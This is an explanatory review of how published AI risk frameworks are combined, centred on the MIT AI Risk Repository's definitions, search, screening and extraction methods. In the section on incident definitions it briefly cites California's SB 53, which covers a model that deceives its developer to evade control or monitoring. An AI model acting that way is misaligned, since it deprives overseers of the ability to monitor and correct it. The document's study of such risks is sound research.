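# Combining published AI risk frameworks: meta-reviews, repositories and causal classification

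## Why AI risk frameworks are being combined

An AI risk framework is a published classification of the risks from artificial intelligence. A typical one has a handful of broad categories, such as misuse or discrimination, with narrower risks under each and a short description of every item. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest collection of these frameworks, a database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland have since expanded. The database now draws on 74 documents, 93% of them published after 2020.

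These documents come from government, industry, universities and think tanks, and were written for different purposes. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a list of risks from generative AI, with actions organisations could take to address them. The same year, a Chinese standards committee, National Technical Committee 260, issued a framework with safety guidelines for developing and applying AI. The German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (now Interface) published its map of risks in 2023 with recommendations for European Union policymakers. Some lists are much narrower, such as Coghlan and Parker's classification of the ways AI could harm nonhuman animals. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the MIT database, summarised all four among the additions in its *Repository Updates* (2024). Other lists are based on past events. Stanley and Lettie,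 at the American research organisation MITRE, built theirs from 135 real incidents involving chatbots.

Two widely cited examples show how much such lists can differ. In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues published a taxonomy that sorted the risks from language models by harm, under six headings: discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards; misinformation harms; malicious uses; harms from human-computer interaction; and environmental and socioeconomic harms. In 2016 Roman Yampolskiy had instead classified the ways an AI system can become dangerous. He combined two stages, before and after deployment, with four causes: deliberate human action, human error, the system's environment, and the system itself, for instance when it improves itself. This gives eight pathways, none of which is defined by the harm that results.

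Slattery and colleagues place the use of a language model to write fake news for political gain on Yampolskiy's grid as a deliberate danger that arises after deployment from an external cause. On Weidinger's list, it is a malicious use and arguably also a misinformation harm. Both classifications are correct, but a reader could not work out one from the other, because propaganda, fraud and cyberattacks can all be deliberate dangers that arise after deployment, and misinformation harms can be intentional or accidental.

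### One word for several risks, several words for one

These differences of purpose matter more because the authors don't share a vocabulary. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which can refer either to data leakage, as when a model reproduces personal details from its training data, or to freedom from surveillance. A government that tracks its citizens with AI may be using a system that leaks no data. The MIT team puts leakage under "privacy and security" and mass surveillance under "malicious actors and misuse". Counting the word "privacy" across frameworks would combine the two.

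Readers can also easily mistake different names for different risks. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio and colleagues, 2024) groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Maham and Küspert's Stiftung Neue Verantwortung map uses unreliability, misuse and systemic risks. A framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists among its additions, uses misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risks. "Malicious use" and "misuse" are close to synonyms. "Malfunctions", "unreliability" and "accident" seem to overlap a good deal, but the headings don't show by how much. Only the Shanghai framework has a heading for loss of control, so readers have to check the definitions in the other two to find out where, or whether, they include it.

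Psychologists call it a jingle fallacy to assume that two things are the same because they share a name, and a jangle fallacy to assume that they differ because their names do. Slattery and colleagues cite that literature. They also found that categories varied widely in breadth, which better naming would not fix. One source has a category called "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake" and another has one called "Noisy Training Data". Noisy data might be one small instance of the human mistake, or it might be unrelated.

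When a risk is worded vaguely, an auditor checking an AI system for it may disagree with the developer about whether the system poses that risk, with no text to settle the question.

### The case for combining, and a reason for caution

None of the documents that Slattery and colleagues compared covered all 24 kinds of risk on their common list. The average document covered eight, and the broadest covered 20. An organisation that adopts one framework therefore also adopts its omissions, usually without knowing what they are. Peter Slattery, the lead author, told VentureBeat (*MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks*) that before the team's database existed, researchers could either spend a lot of time reviewing a scattered literature or rely on a few frameworks and perhaps miss relevant risks. His colleague Neil Thompson told ITPro (*MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest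 AI risks*) that the team would also use the combined list as a checklist for finding shortcomings in how organisations respond, such as a risk that everyone overlooks while attending to another of similar importance.

The checklist is limited by the frameworks it draws on. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue that risks which look like objective properties of AI models in fact reflect people's decisions about which dangers to name, measure and address. They say the technical vocabulary of taxonomies and safeguards legitimises those decisions and favours technical fixes over questions of rights, accountability and remedy. They are writing about the wider debate on AI risk, but their argument also applies to a merged list. If every source framework omits a harm, the combined database will omit it too, and the database's size may make readers less likely to suspect the gap.

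Slattery and colleagues concede much of this. Most of their source documents neither define "risk" nor explain how their categories were chosen, and the team warns that including a risk does not mean endorsing its framing or significance. A synthesis can still count how many documents cover each risk, which a reader could not learn from a single framework. Only 3% mention the welfare of AI systems, for example, and 7% discuss risks from many AI systems interacting. Counting cannot show whether those figures are too low.

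### The vocabulary of a synthesis

A *taxonomy* is a set of defined categories for sorting items. Most frameworks contain one. Researchers who combine frameworks need their own taxonomy to sort the contents of the frameworks they include.

A *meta-review* is a study that collects existing frameworks and combines them by a stated method. Its findings are primarily about those frameworks, whereas an ordinary review of AI risk draws on research about AI systems and their effects.

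Researchers who combine frameworks work with *risk entries*. A risk entry is one category or subcategory of risk as a source framework states it. For example, a 2025 framework by Perlo and colleagues on embodied AI, meaning robots and other systems that act in the physical world, divides risks into physical, informational, economic and social ones. Each of those four categories is a risk entry, and so is any subcategory beneath it. For the MIT database, a researcher copies each entry's name and description word for word into a spreadsheet, with the page number.

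The next step is *coding*, in which a coder uses written rules to assign the entry to a category. The MIT coders went by what the source authors had written and tried not to guess what they meant.

Two entries may describe the same risk, so a database of 1,725 entries is not a list of 1,725 separate risks, although people often quote the number that way. The repetition is useful because it shows how many groups of authors thought a risk worth listing.

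A *living database* is one that its maintainers keep adding to and revising after publication. Its categories can also change. The MIT team began with 23 kinds of risk and later added a twenty-fourth, for risks from interacting AI systems.

### The AI Risk Repository

The AI Risk Repository (the Repository) consists of the MIT database and its two taxonomies. One taxonomy classifies entries by cause (who or what causes the risk, whether intentionally, and when), and the other by type of hazard or harm. The team built the first version from a systematic literature search and released it in August 2024. The team has since released three more versions, followed by a journal article.

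| Release | Date | Frameworks | Risk entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 777 |
| Version 2 | December 2024 | 56 | over 1,000 |
| Version 3 | April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 |
| Version 4 | December 2025 | 74 | over 1,700 |
| Article in *Patterns* | March 2026 | 74 | 1,725 |

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact count for the material in Version 4. As of August 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website index listed no later version.

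Older totals still circulate, partly because the project's own pages give different numbers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page lists more than 1,600 risks from more than 65 frameworks and papers, which is the Version 3 count. The home page pairs the new number of entries with the old number of frameworks, and the announcement of Version 4 ends with a standard description left over from Version 3. The correct number of frameworks is 74. The team added nine to the earlier 65, and both the journal article and the database's main page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, give that total. The announcement also says that Version 4 added about 200 entries, but the totals before and after differ by only 113, so the announced increments are best read as rough.

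The database has grown since its first version mainly through recommendations. Anyone can propose a document through a public form, and the team also asks experts and framework authors. Slattery and colleagues report that they received 44 recommendations between May 2024 and March 2025 and accepted 22. From March to December 2025 they received 78 and accepted nine. The acceptance rate fell from a half to about one in nine, which might mean that the team had already found most of the eligible frameworks, or that the later suggestions fitted the criteria less well. At the end of 2024 the MIT AI Risk Initiative planned to publish an update every quarter of 2025, but it published only two that year. The journal article describes review cycles twice a year, and in it the team promises to mark the website clearly if the database ever becomes a static archive.

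The Initiative belongs to MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the technical and economic foundations of progress in computing. Neil Thompson directs FutureTech, Alexander Saeri is the Initiative's project director, and Slattery leads the Initiative's engagement with outside users. The Repository's ten authors also include people from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and from Harmony Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI systems for risks. The authors declare the link to Harmony Intelligence as a potential conflict of interest and state that it did not influence the study.

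Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until recently, funded the Repository. Slattery and colleagues state that it had no role in the design, analysis or reporting. There is no simple public figure for its contribution to the Repository. Open Philanthropy's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology AI Trends and Impacts Research* (2025) records a recommended gift of $3.6 million, but this was for all of Thompson's research on the trends and impacts of AI and computing. The funder made the gift under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, so it had a prior interest in some of the risks the Repository catalogues. Domino and Weedon would want readers to know this, although it is not evidence of bias in the coding.

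The team has built connected datasets around the Repository. They cover reported incidents, mitigations (actions that people propose or take to reduce a risk), governance documents and expert priorities. The governance dataset, a joint project with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers more than 1,000 documents (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026). For the dataset of expert priorities, the MIT AI Risk Initiative had 272 experts rank risks by severity, responsibility and vulnerability.

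The datasets correspond to later stages of a process with a fairly fixed order, because a mistake at one stage carries into the next. Researchers first define what counts as a risk, so that they can determine which documents and items qualify. They then collect the frameworks, extract the entries and code them. They can use the coded entries to compare one kind of risk with another, governments with companies, and the lists with recorded incidents or with the tests that developers run on their models. A count of mentions does not measure how likely a risk is or how much damage it would do, so weighting the risks requires evidence from outside the frameworks, such as expert judgement. Last, someone has to act on the result by matching risks to mitigations and deciding which mitigations to pay for.

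## Deciding what counts as a risk, a hazard, a harm or a threat

Slattery and colleagues define an AI risk in the Repository as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. They took the wording from the glossary of the Society for Risk Analysis (2018), a professional association of risk researchers. It is the first of the glossary's seven definitions of risk, and probably the loosest. Others refer to uncertainty, the severity of the consequences or deviation from a reference value.

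The glossary has seven definitions of risk because the committee behind it thought it unrealistic to expect agreement on one. *The Words of Risk Analysis*, a book chapter, quotes a 1996 talk to the Society in which the risk researcher Stan Kaplan recalled an earlier attempt. When the Society was new, it set up a committee to define "risk", which gave up after four years and suggested that each author choose a definition and explain it clearly. Most of the frameworks in the Repository don't give a clear definition.

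The 2018 committee avoided the problem by separating the idea of a risk from the ways of measuring it. A risk can be measured by listing scenarios with the probability and consequence of each, or by the expected number of deaths in a year, but the committee considered neither measure to be the risk itself. This distinction suits a database of other people's lists, because the team can record that something might go wrong even when the source gives no probability or severity.

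### One leak in seven vocabularies

Suppose a hospital trains a language model on its letters to patients, and the model memorises some of them. After release, the model responds to a user's prompt by reproducing a letter with a patient's name and diagnosis. Her employer sees it and dismisses her, and a regulator fines the hospital. The Repository puts such leaks in one privacy subdomain, whether someone extracts the records deliberately or finds them by accident.

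The most orderly definitions come from product safety. *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, is advice from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC to people who draft product standards. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines risk in almost the same way, and *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) compares the Act with the standards. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST, instead combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. NIST is now revising that framework.

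ISO's *Risk management* (2018), or ISO 31000, is a guideline for organisations facing any kind of risk. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good, so the chance that an AI model saves doctors time is also a risk. A third edition is at the committee-draft stage.

In computer security, risk depends on an opponent or some other threat. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, defines risk as the potential for a threat to exploit weaknesses in an organisation's assets and so harm the organisation. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, lists this among the definitions of risk on its website.

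*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), distinguishes incidents from hazards by whether harm has happened. An AI incident is an event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. An AI hazard is one in which these could plausibly lead to harm. The harms listed include violations of human rights and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

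| Vocabulary | Hazard or other source | Threat | Risk | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society for Risk Analysis | The memorised letters | A person who intends to extract them | The possibility of a leak | The patient's distress |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | The memorised letters | No definition | Probability and severity of damage to her health | Illness that follows the disclosure |
| EU AI Act, Article 3 | No definition | No definition | Probability and severity of harm to her | Illness, or a breach of her rights |
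| NIST | No separate term | A possible result of the leak | Probability of the leak and size of its consequences | Any negative impact, from the patient to society |
| ISO 31000 | The memorised letters, as a "risk source" | A possible result of uncertainty | Effect of uncertainty about leaks on the hospital's objectives | No definition; the fine is a "consequence" |
| Computer security (ENISA) | Memorisation, as a vulnerability | The person extracting the letters | The potential for that person to succeed | Damage to the hospital |
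| OECD | Any circumstance that could plausibly lead to the leak | No definition | A kind of hazard | The violation of her rights |

Guide 51 and the AI Act define risk in nearly the same words but cover different harms. Under Guide 51, a patient's loss of privacy counts as a harm only if it damages the patient's health or property. Under the Act, the loss of privacy is enough because, as Golpayegani and colleagues point out, the Act covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety. A hospital using ISO 31000 or the ENISA definition could consider only its own objectives and assets and leave out the patient.

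NIST and Guide 51 also attach probability to different events. If a hundred letters leak and one patient falls ill as a result, NIST's probability is that of a leak and Guide 51's is that of the illness. The hospital could correctly report a high probability under NIST and a low one under Guide 51.

"Threat" can mean either a possible result or a cause. In ISO 31000 and the NIST text, threats and opportunities are possible results. In computer security, a threat is what causes the harm. The Society for Risk Analysis allows two meanings, a source of risk of any kind (such as an earthquake) and an intention to attack. If a user triggers the leak by accident, there is no threat in the second sense, but the patient is harmed just as much.

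Definitions also differ on how hazard relates to risk. In Guide 51, a hazard is one component of a risk, whereas Perset and Aranda count AI-related risks as hazards if they could lead to incidents. IEC (2013) notes in its electrotechnical vocabulary that the French word *risque* can mean either a hazard, as in *risque de choc électrique* (electric shock hazard), or the combination of probability and severity.

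Perset and Aranda add that developing a system can cause harm before anyone uses it, for instance when training infringes copyright. By the same reasoning, if the hospital had no legal right to train on the letters, the incident began with the training, and the leak was a later stage.

### Whether a near miss is an incident

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If a tester extracts a letter before release and the hospital withdraws the model, the event is a hazard under the OECD definitions. It would be an incident in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases whose definition of an incident includes near harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents, but notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025.

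Legal definitions are usually narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The EU AI Act defines only a "serious incident", which requires actual harm, such as a death or an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights. The hospital's leak might qualify on the second ground. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, defines a "critical safety incident" in four ways. Three require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, deceives its developer to evade control or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer may therefore have to report an event that has harmed nobody, but an ordinary leak of medical records would fit none of the four definitions. Anyone comparing a list of risks with incident records needs to know which definition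 the record-keepers used.

### Causes, properties and outcomes on one list

Because the coders kept to the source authors' wording, the database includes every use of "risk" described above. The Domain Taxonomy, with its 24 subdomains, has the same mixture:

- "Competitive dynamics" is a cause. Its description says that racing between developers increases the risk that they release unsafe systems, so the word "risk" there refers to a later event.
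- "Lack of transparency or interpretability" is a property of a system.
- "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" is about what a system can do. By its own description, mass harm also needs a malicious person, a misaligned system or a malfunction.
- Cyberattacks are events.
- Increased inequality is an outcome.

One subdomain, for security "vulnerabilities and attacks", combines a property with an event.

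A single chain of events can include all of these categories. Suppose competition leads a company to release a model early, and the company can't interpret the model well enough to notice that it is good at hacking. A criminal then uses it to attack a bank, and poorer customers lose their savings. An author who lists every step contributes five entries: competition, interpretability, capabilities, cyberattacks and inequality. Another author, equally worried about the same chain of events, may write only "cyberattacks". In a count of entries, the first author's worry has five times the weight of the second's.

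Events and existing conditions are also hard to rank together by likelihood and severity. It makes sense to estimate the likelihood of a cyberattack in the next year, but much less sense to estimate the likelihood of a lack of interpretability, because developers already have models they can't fully explain. The severity of a lack of interpretability also depends on what it causes.

One of the measures in the Society for Risk Analysis glossary makes the difficulty exact. It multiplies three quantities:

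expected damage = P(hazard) × P(exposure, given the hazard) × expected damage, given both

With invented figures for the hospital, there might be a 50% chance that the model has memorised letters, a 10% chance that someone extracts one if it has, and $100,000 of damage if they do. The expected damage is 0.5 × 0.1 × $100,000, or $5,000. A database might hold separate entries for memorisation, data extraction and financial loss to patients, each corresponding to one factor in that product. Giving each entry the full $5,000 and adding them up would count the same damage three times, and ranking the factors would mean comparing probabilities with a sum of money.

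### The entries that failed the definition

The coders discarded only 87 of the 1,725 entries, about 5%, for not fitting the team's definition. One was "Governance - Regulation", from a framework that did not explain how regulation was itself a risk. The Domain Taxonomy has a subdomain for governance failure, so the problem was the entry's wording rather than its subject. The team kept an entry called "Resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift", although resilience is something developers want. Readers have to infer the risk, which is presumably a lack of resilience.

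Another 136 entries were too vague to classify by cause, and the coders could classify 1,480. Those three figures add up to 1,703, which leaves 22 entries unexplained. They may be among the entries the team describes as too broad to code, such as "damage to political and economic institutions", but Slattery and colleagues don't give a separate number for such entries.

The published total of 1,725 includes the discarded entries, and would be 1,638 without them. The team accurately calls the 1,725 entries "potential risks" in its results, but leaves out the word "potential" in the article's summary.

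The team could place slightly more entries, 1,506, in the Domain Taxonomy. They say this taxonomy covers "hazards and harms", and elsewhere describe it as a classification by effects. This is confusing for a reader who knows Guide 51, where a hazard is a source of harm and so comes before the effect. The team intended the Causal Taxonomy to capture what comes before a risk and the Domain Taxonomy to capture what follows. However, the Domain Taxonomy includes competition between developers and weak regulation, which both come before a risk.

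The rules for choosing documents are similarly imprecise. After registering its protocol, the team decided to exclude documents that discuss sources of risk at a high level of abstraction, yet it included Steimers and Schneider's *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*. That paper may have qualified because it is specific about those sources. If so, whole frameworks of causes can enter the database as long as they are detailed enough.

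### Ontologies that keep the roles apart

Other researchers have tried to give each of these terms a single meaning. Golpayegani and colleagues at Trinity College Dublin built the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), a machine-readable model of concepts and the relations between them, for people who must document risks under the EU AI Act. Where the Act does not define a concept, they mostly used a definition from ISO standards.

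AIRO has 56 classes, and the ones about risk form a chain. A *risk source* can give rise to a *risk*, the risk has a direct *consequence*, and the consequence has an *impact* on individuals, groups, society or the environment. Hazards and threats are types of risk source. A *vulnerability* is a property that leaves a system susceptible to a risk source. In the hospital's case, the letters in the training data would be a hazard, a person trying to extract them would be a threat, and the model's tendency to memorise would be a vulnerability. The risk is that a letter leaks. The hospital's breach of confidentiality is the consequence, and the patient's dismissal is the impact.

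Golpayegani and colleagues separated consequence from impact in response to a complaint that ISO's standards focus on organisations, while the Act focuses on the people AI affects. A *control* can act anywhere along the chain. The hospital could remove names from the letters before training, filter the model's output, or help the patient afterwards.

The team tried the ontology on one invented case and two real ones. One of the real cases is VioGén, a system that Spanish police use to estimate whether the same person will assault a victim of gender violence again. Victims answer a questionnaire, and ambiguous questions could lead to a wrong score. Officers could raise the score as a safeguard, but an external audit found that they mostly trusted the score despite warning signs. Some victims could then go without protection. A flat list would have separate entries for data quality, overreliance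 and physical harm. An ontology can record that the data quality problem leads to the physical harm, and that overreliance is how the safeguard failed.

The companion Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) supplies more specific terms. It has 402 classes, including 44 risk sources and 118 purposes for using AI, but only four consequences and five impacts. It therefore covers outcomes too coarsely to replace the Domain Taxonomy. Golpayegani and colleagues do not present it as exhaustive.

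Other researchers reused AIRO in 22 of the 63 works citing its original paper, and VAIR in eight of the 58 works citing the VAIR paper. IBM Research is among the users. This is decent evidence that people can build things with AIRO, but weaker evidence that they would use it consistently, because the team checked logical consistency, technical quality and the three cases but did not compare how different people would describe the same case.

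### What precision would cost

Converting the Repository's entries to this form would be hard because many are as short as "Privacy risks". To place that entry in AIRO's chain, a coder would have to decide whether it refers to the memorising, the extraction, the disclosure or the damage to the patient, and the Repository's coders had a rule against guessing what authors meant. The 136 entries that were too vague to code on three questions about cause could hardly be coded on a longer set.

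An entry also has no single correct role. ISO 31000 notes that an event can be a source of risk. A leak of medical records is an outcome for an author concerned with privacy and a source of risk for one concerned with identity theft. Both authors would be right, so giving "data leak" a single label would misrepresent one of them.

Stricter definitions would also exclude some topics. Guide 51 limits harm to people, property and the environment, so an AI system's suffering would not count as harm in its own right. The Repository has a subdomain for AI welfare, which few frameworks mention, and a narrower definition would have excluded even those few mentions.

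Sidhu and colleagues distinguish legal definitions, which have to be reconciled because they fix people's obligations, from classification schemes, which can coexist because they are used to answer different questions. The Repository imposes no obligations, and its loose definition is the better choice for finding risks a user had not thought of, but it is a serious weakness for counting or ranking risks. A modest fix would be to keep the source documents' wording and add a column stating whether each entry describes a cause, a property, a capability, an event or an outcome, with "unclear" as a permitted answer. Users could then count outcomes only with other outcomes, though every entry would require one more judgement.

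## Finding the frameworks and extracting their risks

The Repository's loose definition of risk excluded only about 5% of entries, so its contents depend much more on which documents the team found than on that definition. Slattery and colleagues searched using a rapid form of systematic review, in which researchers fix their search terms and selection rules in advance so that others can repeat the work. The team registered its protocol in April 2024 and ran the search on 4 April.

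They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven servers for preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for peer review. The servers were arXiv, SSRN, Research Square, TechRxiv, medRxiv, bioRxiv and ChemRxiv. A record matched if its title, abstract or keywords contained three things:

- "artificial intelligence", "artificial general intelligence" or either abbreviation
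- "framework", "review" or a word beginning with "taxonom"
- "risk", "harm" or "hazard"

The team names "overview" among its chosen terms, but the published search string omits it, along with "survey", "classification" and "danger". The team found Hendrycks and colleagues' *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* through an expert. It found Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*, which it later adapted into its own Causal Taxonomy, in another paper's citations. Neither title matches the search string, although the abstracts might.

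The databases returned 13,171 records. The team then checked the references of the articles it had included, looked for later works that cited them, and asked experts for suggestions. This brought the total to 17,288 unique records. The team screened 7,945 of them by title and abstract, read 91 documents in full and included 43. It has since added 31 more.

| Route | First 43 documents | Added later | Total | Reports among them |
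|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database search | 21 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| Citation chasing | 13 | 0 | 13 | 2 |
| Expert suggestions | 9 | 31 | 40 | 13 |

The database search found 28% of the current documents and none of the 15 reports. Scopus and preprint servers hold few publications by governments and think tanks, so the US list of generative AI risks and the *International AI Safety Report* were included because someone suggested them. Asking experts was clearly necessary, but it means that more than half of the collection depends on who knew or had heard of the team.

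### Deciding when to stop reading

To avoid reading every abstract, the team used ASReview, free software for active learning. Two screeners first labelled 264 random records as relevant or irrelevant. The software trained a model on those labels, estimated how likely each unread record was to be relevant, and showed the screeners the most likely ones first. It updated its estimates as they added labels. If the estimates are good, nearly all the relevant records appear early and the screeners can leave the rest unread.

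It is hard to know when that point has come. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, warned that active-learning methods lacked robust criteria for stopping. The MIT team took its criteria from Boetje and van de Schoot (2024), in *The SAFE procedure*, who recommend stopping only when four conditions hold:

- The screeners have found every key paper on a list they drew up beforehand.
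- They have screened at least twice the estimated number of relevant records.
- They have screened at least 10% of all records.
- They have found nothing relevant in the last 50 records, or some similar number.

Boetje and van de Schoot offer the numbers as examples and did not compare their procedure with other stopping rules. Some of the conditions are weak when relevant records are rare. The number of relevant records is estimated from the random sample, in which each relevant record represents about 50 in the database results. If the sample contained two, the estimate would be 100, and screening 200 records would meet the condition based on that estimate.

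A run of 50 irrelevant records also proves little unless the ranking is good. Suppose that 20 relevant documents were scattered at random among the 9,343 records that nobody screened. The chance of reading 50 of those records and missing all 20 would be:

(1 − 50/9,343)^20 ≈ 0.90

Only three of the team's four key papers had appeared by the time the screeners met the other conditions. The software had placed the fourth several thousand records further down. The team blames a bug, but the model could also have simply ranked the paper badly. It compared records by their words, giving more weight to distinctive ones. The screeners replaced it with a neural network that used sBERT, a tool for representing the meaning of sentences, and each screener found the missing paper within the first two records. They continued until 50 records in a row yielded nothing, and then rechecked records they had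 rejected.

*Recall* is the share of eligible documents that a search finds. Before the team changed the model, the search had found three of the four key papers, but with so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 19% to 99%. Finding the fourth paper doesn't raise the estimate to 100%, because the team changed the model in order to find it. Four key papers are too few to show whether the search reached the 95% recall that the stopping conditions are meant to achieve.

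Tests elsewhere are fairly encouraging. Verdonschot, Dilles and colleagues (2026), in *To include or not to include?*, simulated the procedure on four sets of records from reviews of medication management. In three, the best set-up found every eligible study after screening only 10–11% of the records. In the largest set, where 0.08% of records were eligible, that set-up found 87% of the eligible studies, while a simpler word-based model found them all. Eligible documents were almost as rare in the MIT search (21 of 13,171, or 0.16%), but there the word-based model failed. Using two different models seems wise when there are so few documents to find.

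The later additions are better evidence of what the whole process missed. At least eight of the 31 were already public by the end of 2023. Some were government reports that the databases would not have held, but the team searched arXiv, where Everitt and colleagues' *AGI Safety Literature Review* had been available since 2018. Its abstract may have lacked a word from the search string, or the paper may have been among the unscreened records.

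The checks on human judgement were also limited. The two screeners first compared their decisions on 23 random articles and agreed on 21. Almost all random records are irrelevant, so two people who rejected everything would have agreed on all 23. One person then judged the full texts of 91 documents. A colleague repeated only about nine of those decisions (10%) and agreed every time.

### What the selection rules leave out

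The team wanted broad classifications of AI risk that apply across places and industries. It excluded non-English texts because it lacked the resources to find and translate them. Of the 74 documents included, 11 still have a corresponding author in China. The United States, the United Kingdom, China and Germany together account for 55, and no African country has any.

Combining frameworks can dilute a bias peculiar to one group of authors, but not a bias that nearly all groups share. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) used the Repository's categories to classify news reports because earlier work had suggested that a single expert taxonomy may reflect its authors' biases and represent international views poorly.

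The team also left out lists for a single sector, such as health care or finance, so risks that people discuss mainly within one profession will look rarer than they are. It excluded book chapters, theses, commentaries and editorials because pilot searches suggested that they would add many records to screen and few relevant ones. This was reasonable, but scholars in law and the humanities publish more of their work in books, so some of their classifications may be missing.

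The team added two of the rules after registering the protocol. One excludes documents about a single category of risk. For example, it rules out a detailed taxonomy of unfair decisions but allows a general list with one line on unfairness. This keeps well-studied topics from filling the database, but it also leaves out the finest distinctions within those topics. The team seems to have interpreted "category" broadly, since it accepted Marchal and colleagues' taxonomy of generative AI misuse, Hammond and colleagues' report on risks from interacting AI systems, and Coghlan and Parker's list of harms to animals.

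The other late rule excludes abstract discussions of the sources of risk and documents about how to assess risk. It favours lists of things that could go wrong over explanations of why they would, which could affect any later count of causes.

Researchers register protocols partly so that they can't adjust the rules after seeing which documents the rules would remove. Slattery and colleagues disclose both changes and say they wanted to keep only the most relevant documents. Neither rule obviously favours a particular conclusion, but a different team following only the registered protocol would have ended up with a different collection.

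The total of 74 results from all these rules. Golpayegani and colleagues cite it as evidence that at least 74 AI risk frameworks exist, as do Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*. That minimum is correct, but the number of published frameworks must be considerably higher because the count omits every sector-specific and non-English one.

### Updating by recommendation

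Every framework the team has added since the first version came from a recommendation, not a new database search. The acceptance rate fell from one in two before March 2025 to about one in nine afterwards.

At least four of the last nine frameworks added date from 2024 or earlier, including a UK government paper from 2023, so the fall does not mean that the team had run out of older eligible frameworks to find. Publicity is another possible explanation. Suggestions roughly doubled, from about four a month to nine, and people who had only heard of the project might know its rules less well. The field may also have changed. Golpayegani and colleagues note a growing number of taxonomies for particular sectors and technologies, many of which the team would have to reject. The reasons for the 69 rejections since March 2025 would show which explanation matters most.

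Recommendations turn up reports that no academic database covers, and they take little effort. *A systematic evidence review and common frame of reference* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) also lists the documents under consideration, so anyone can check whether a suggestion is pending. But nobody can repeat a series of recommendations or say what share of the literature it covered. Framework authors who know about the Repository can suggest their own work, while an equally good list by someone who doesn't know about it may never come up. A risk could become more common in the database over time because researchers' thinking has changed, or just because different people are sending suggestions.

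Repeating the search would take less work than running it the first time. Boetje and van de Schoot point out that a team updating a review can train the software on the records it has already labelled, and the MIT team has thousands of them.

### Extraction and duplicate entries

Copying entries word for word keeps researchers' paraphrases out of the data. But only one researcher extracted the risks from each document, deciding which headings described risks and how many levels of the hierarchy to include, so there is no measure of how often two researchers would have decided differently.

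Two of the 74 documents, an article by Sharma and the AI Verify Foundation's test report on a credit-risk model, yielded no entries. The 1,725 entries therefore come from 72 documents, an average of 24 each, but the number varies widely. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's rough figures, the nine frameworks added in April 2025 contributed about 600 entries, a third of the database, though they make up an eighth of the documents.

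The level of detail extracted from a framework also affects its share of the database. AIR 2024, a taxonomy drawn from government regulations and company policies, has 314 risk categories. It was one of 13 frameworks added in December 2024, which together contributed only about 300 entries, so the extractor probably stopped above AIR 2024's most detailed level. Extracting every level would have made AIR 2024 the source of about a sixth of the database.

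Three related documents by Weidinger and colleagues illustrate most of the ways duplicates arise. The 2022 taxonomy divides six broad areas into 20 narrower risks. The area "Information Hazards", for example, includes the risk "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information". Both the area and the risk count as entries, so one document can produce two entries for the same concern about leaks.

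The team also included a 2021 preprint and a 2023 paper by the same lead author. Slattery and colleagues describe some of the risks in these documents as "near-identical" to those in the 2022 version, and they combined the descriptions when they wrote their coding rules, but the database still lists them separately. If all three documents list the leak, it has at least three entries and appears in 4% of documents, compared with 3% for AI welfare, even though the three documents come largely from one research group.

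Other pairs raise the same problem. The collection includes the interim and full versions of the *International AI Safety Report* and two versions of a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons.

Literature reviews add another kind of repetition. The team excluded documents that only cite other people's classifications, but it accepted reviews that propose their own. At least 27 of the 74 documents are narrative or systematic reviews. When a reviewer restates a risk from an older list, the risk gains an entry even though no one has independently identified it again.

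Even unconnected authors often describe the same risk. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for an AI auditing company, looked for the leakage of personal data in seven outside frameworks. They judged it an exact match to items in AIR 2024 and IBM's *AI Risk Atlas*, and a close match to "Data Privacy" in the US list of generative AI risks. All three documents are in the Repository, and the repetition here reflects agreement between a company, a government institute and a group of researchers. Recording links between entries as exact, close or narrow, as the auditors did, would let users count distinct risks without deleting any of the original wording.

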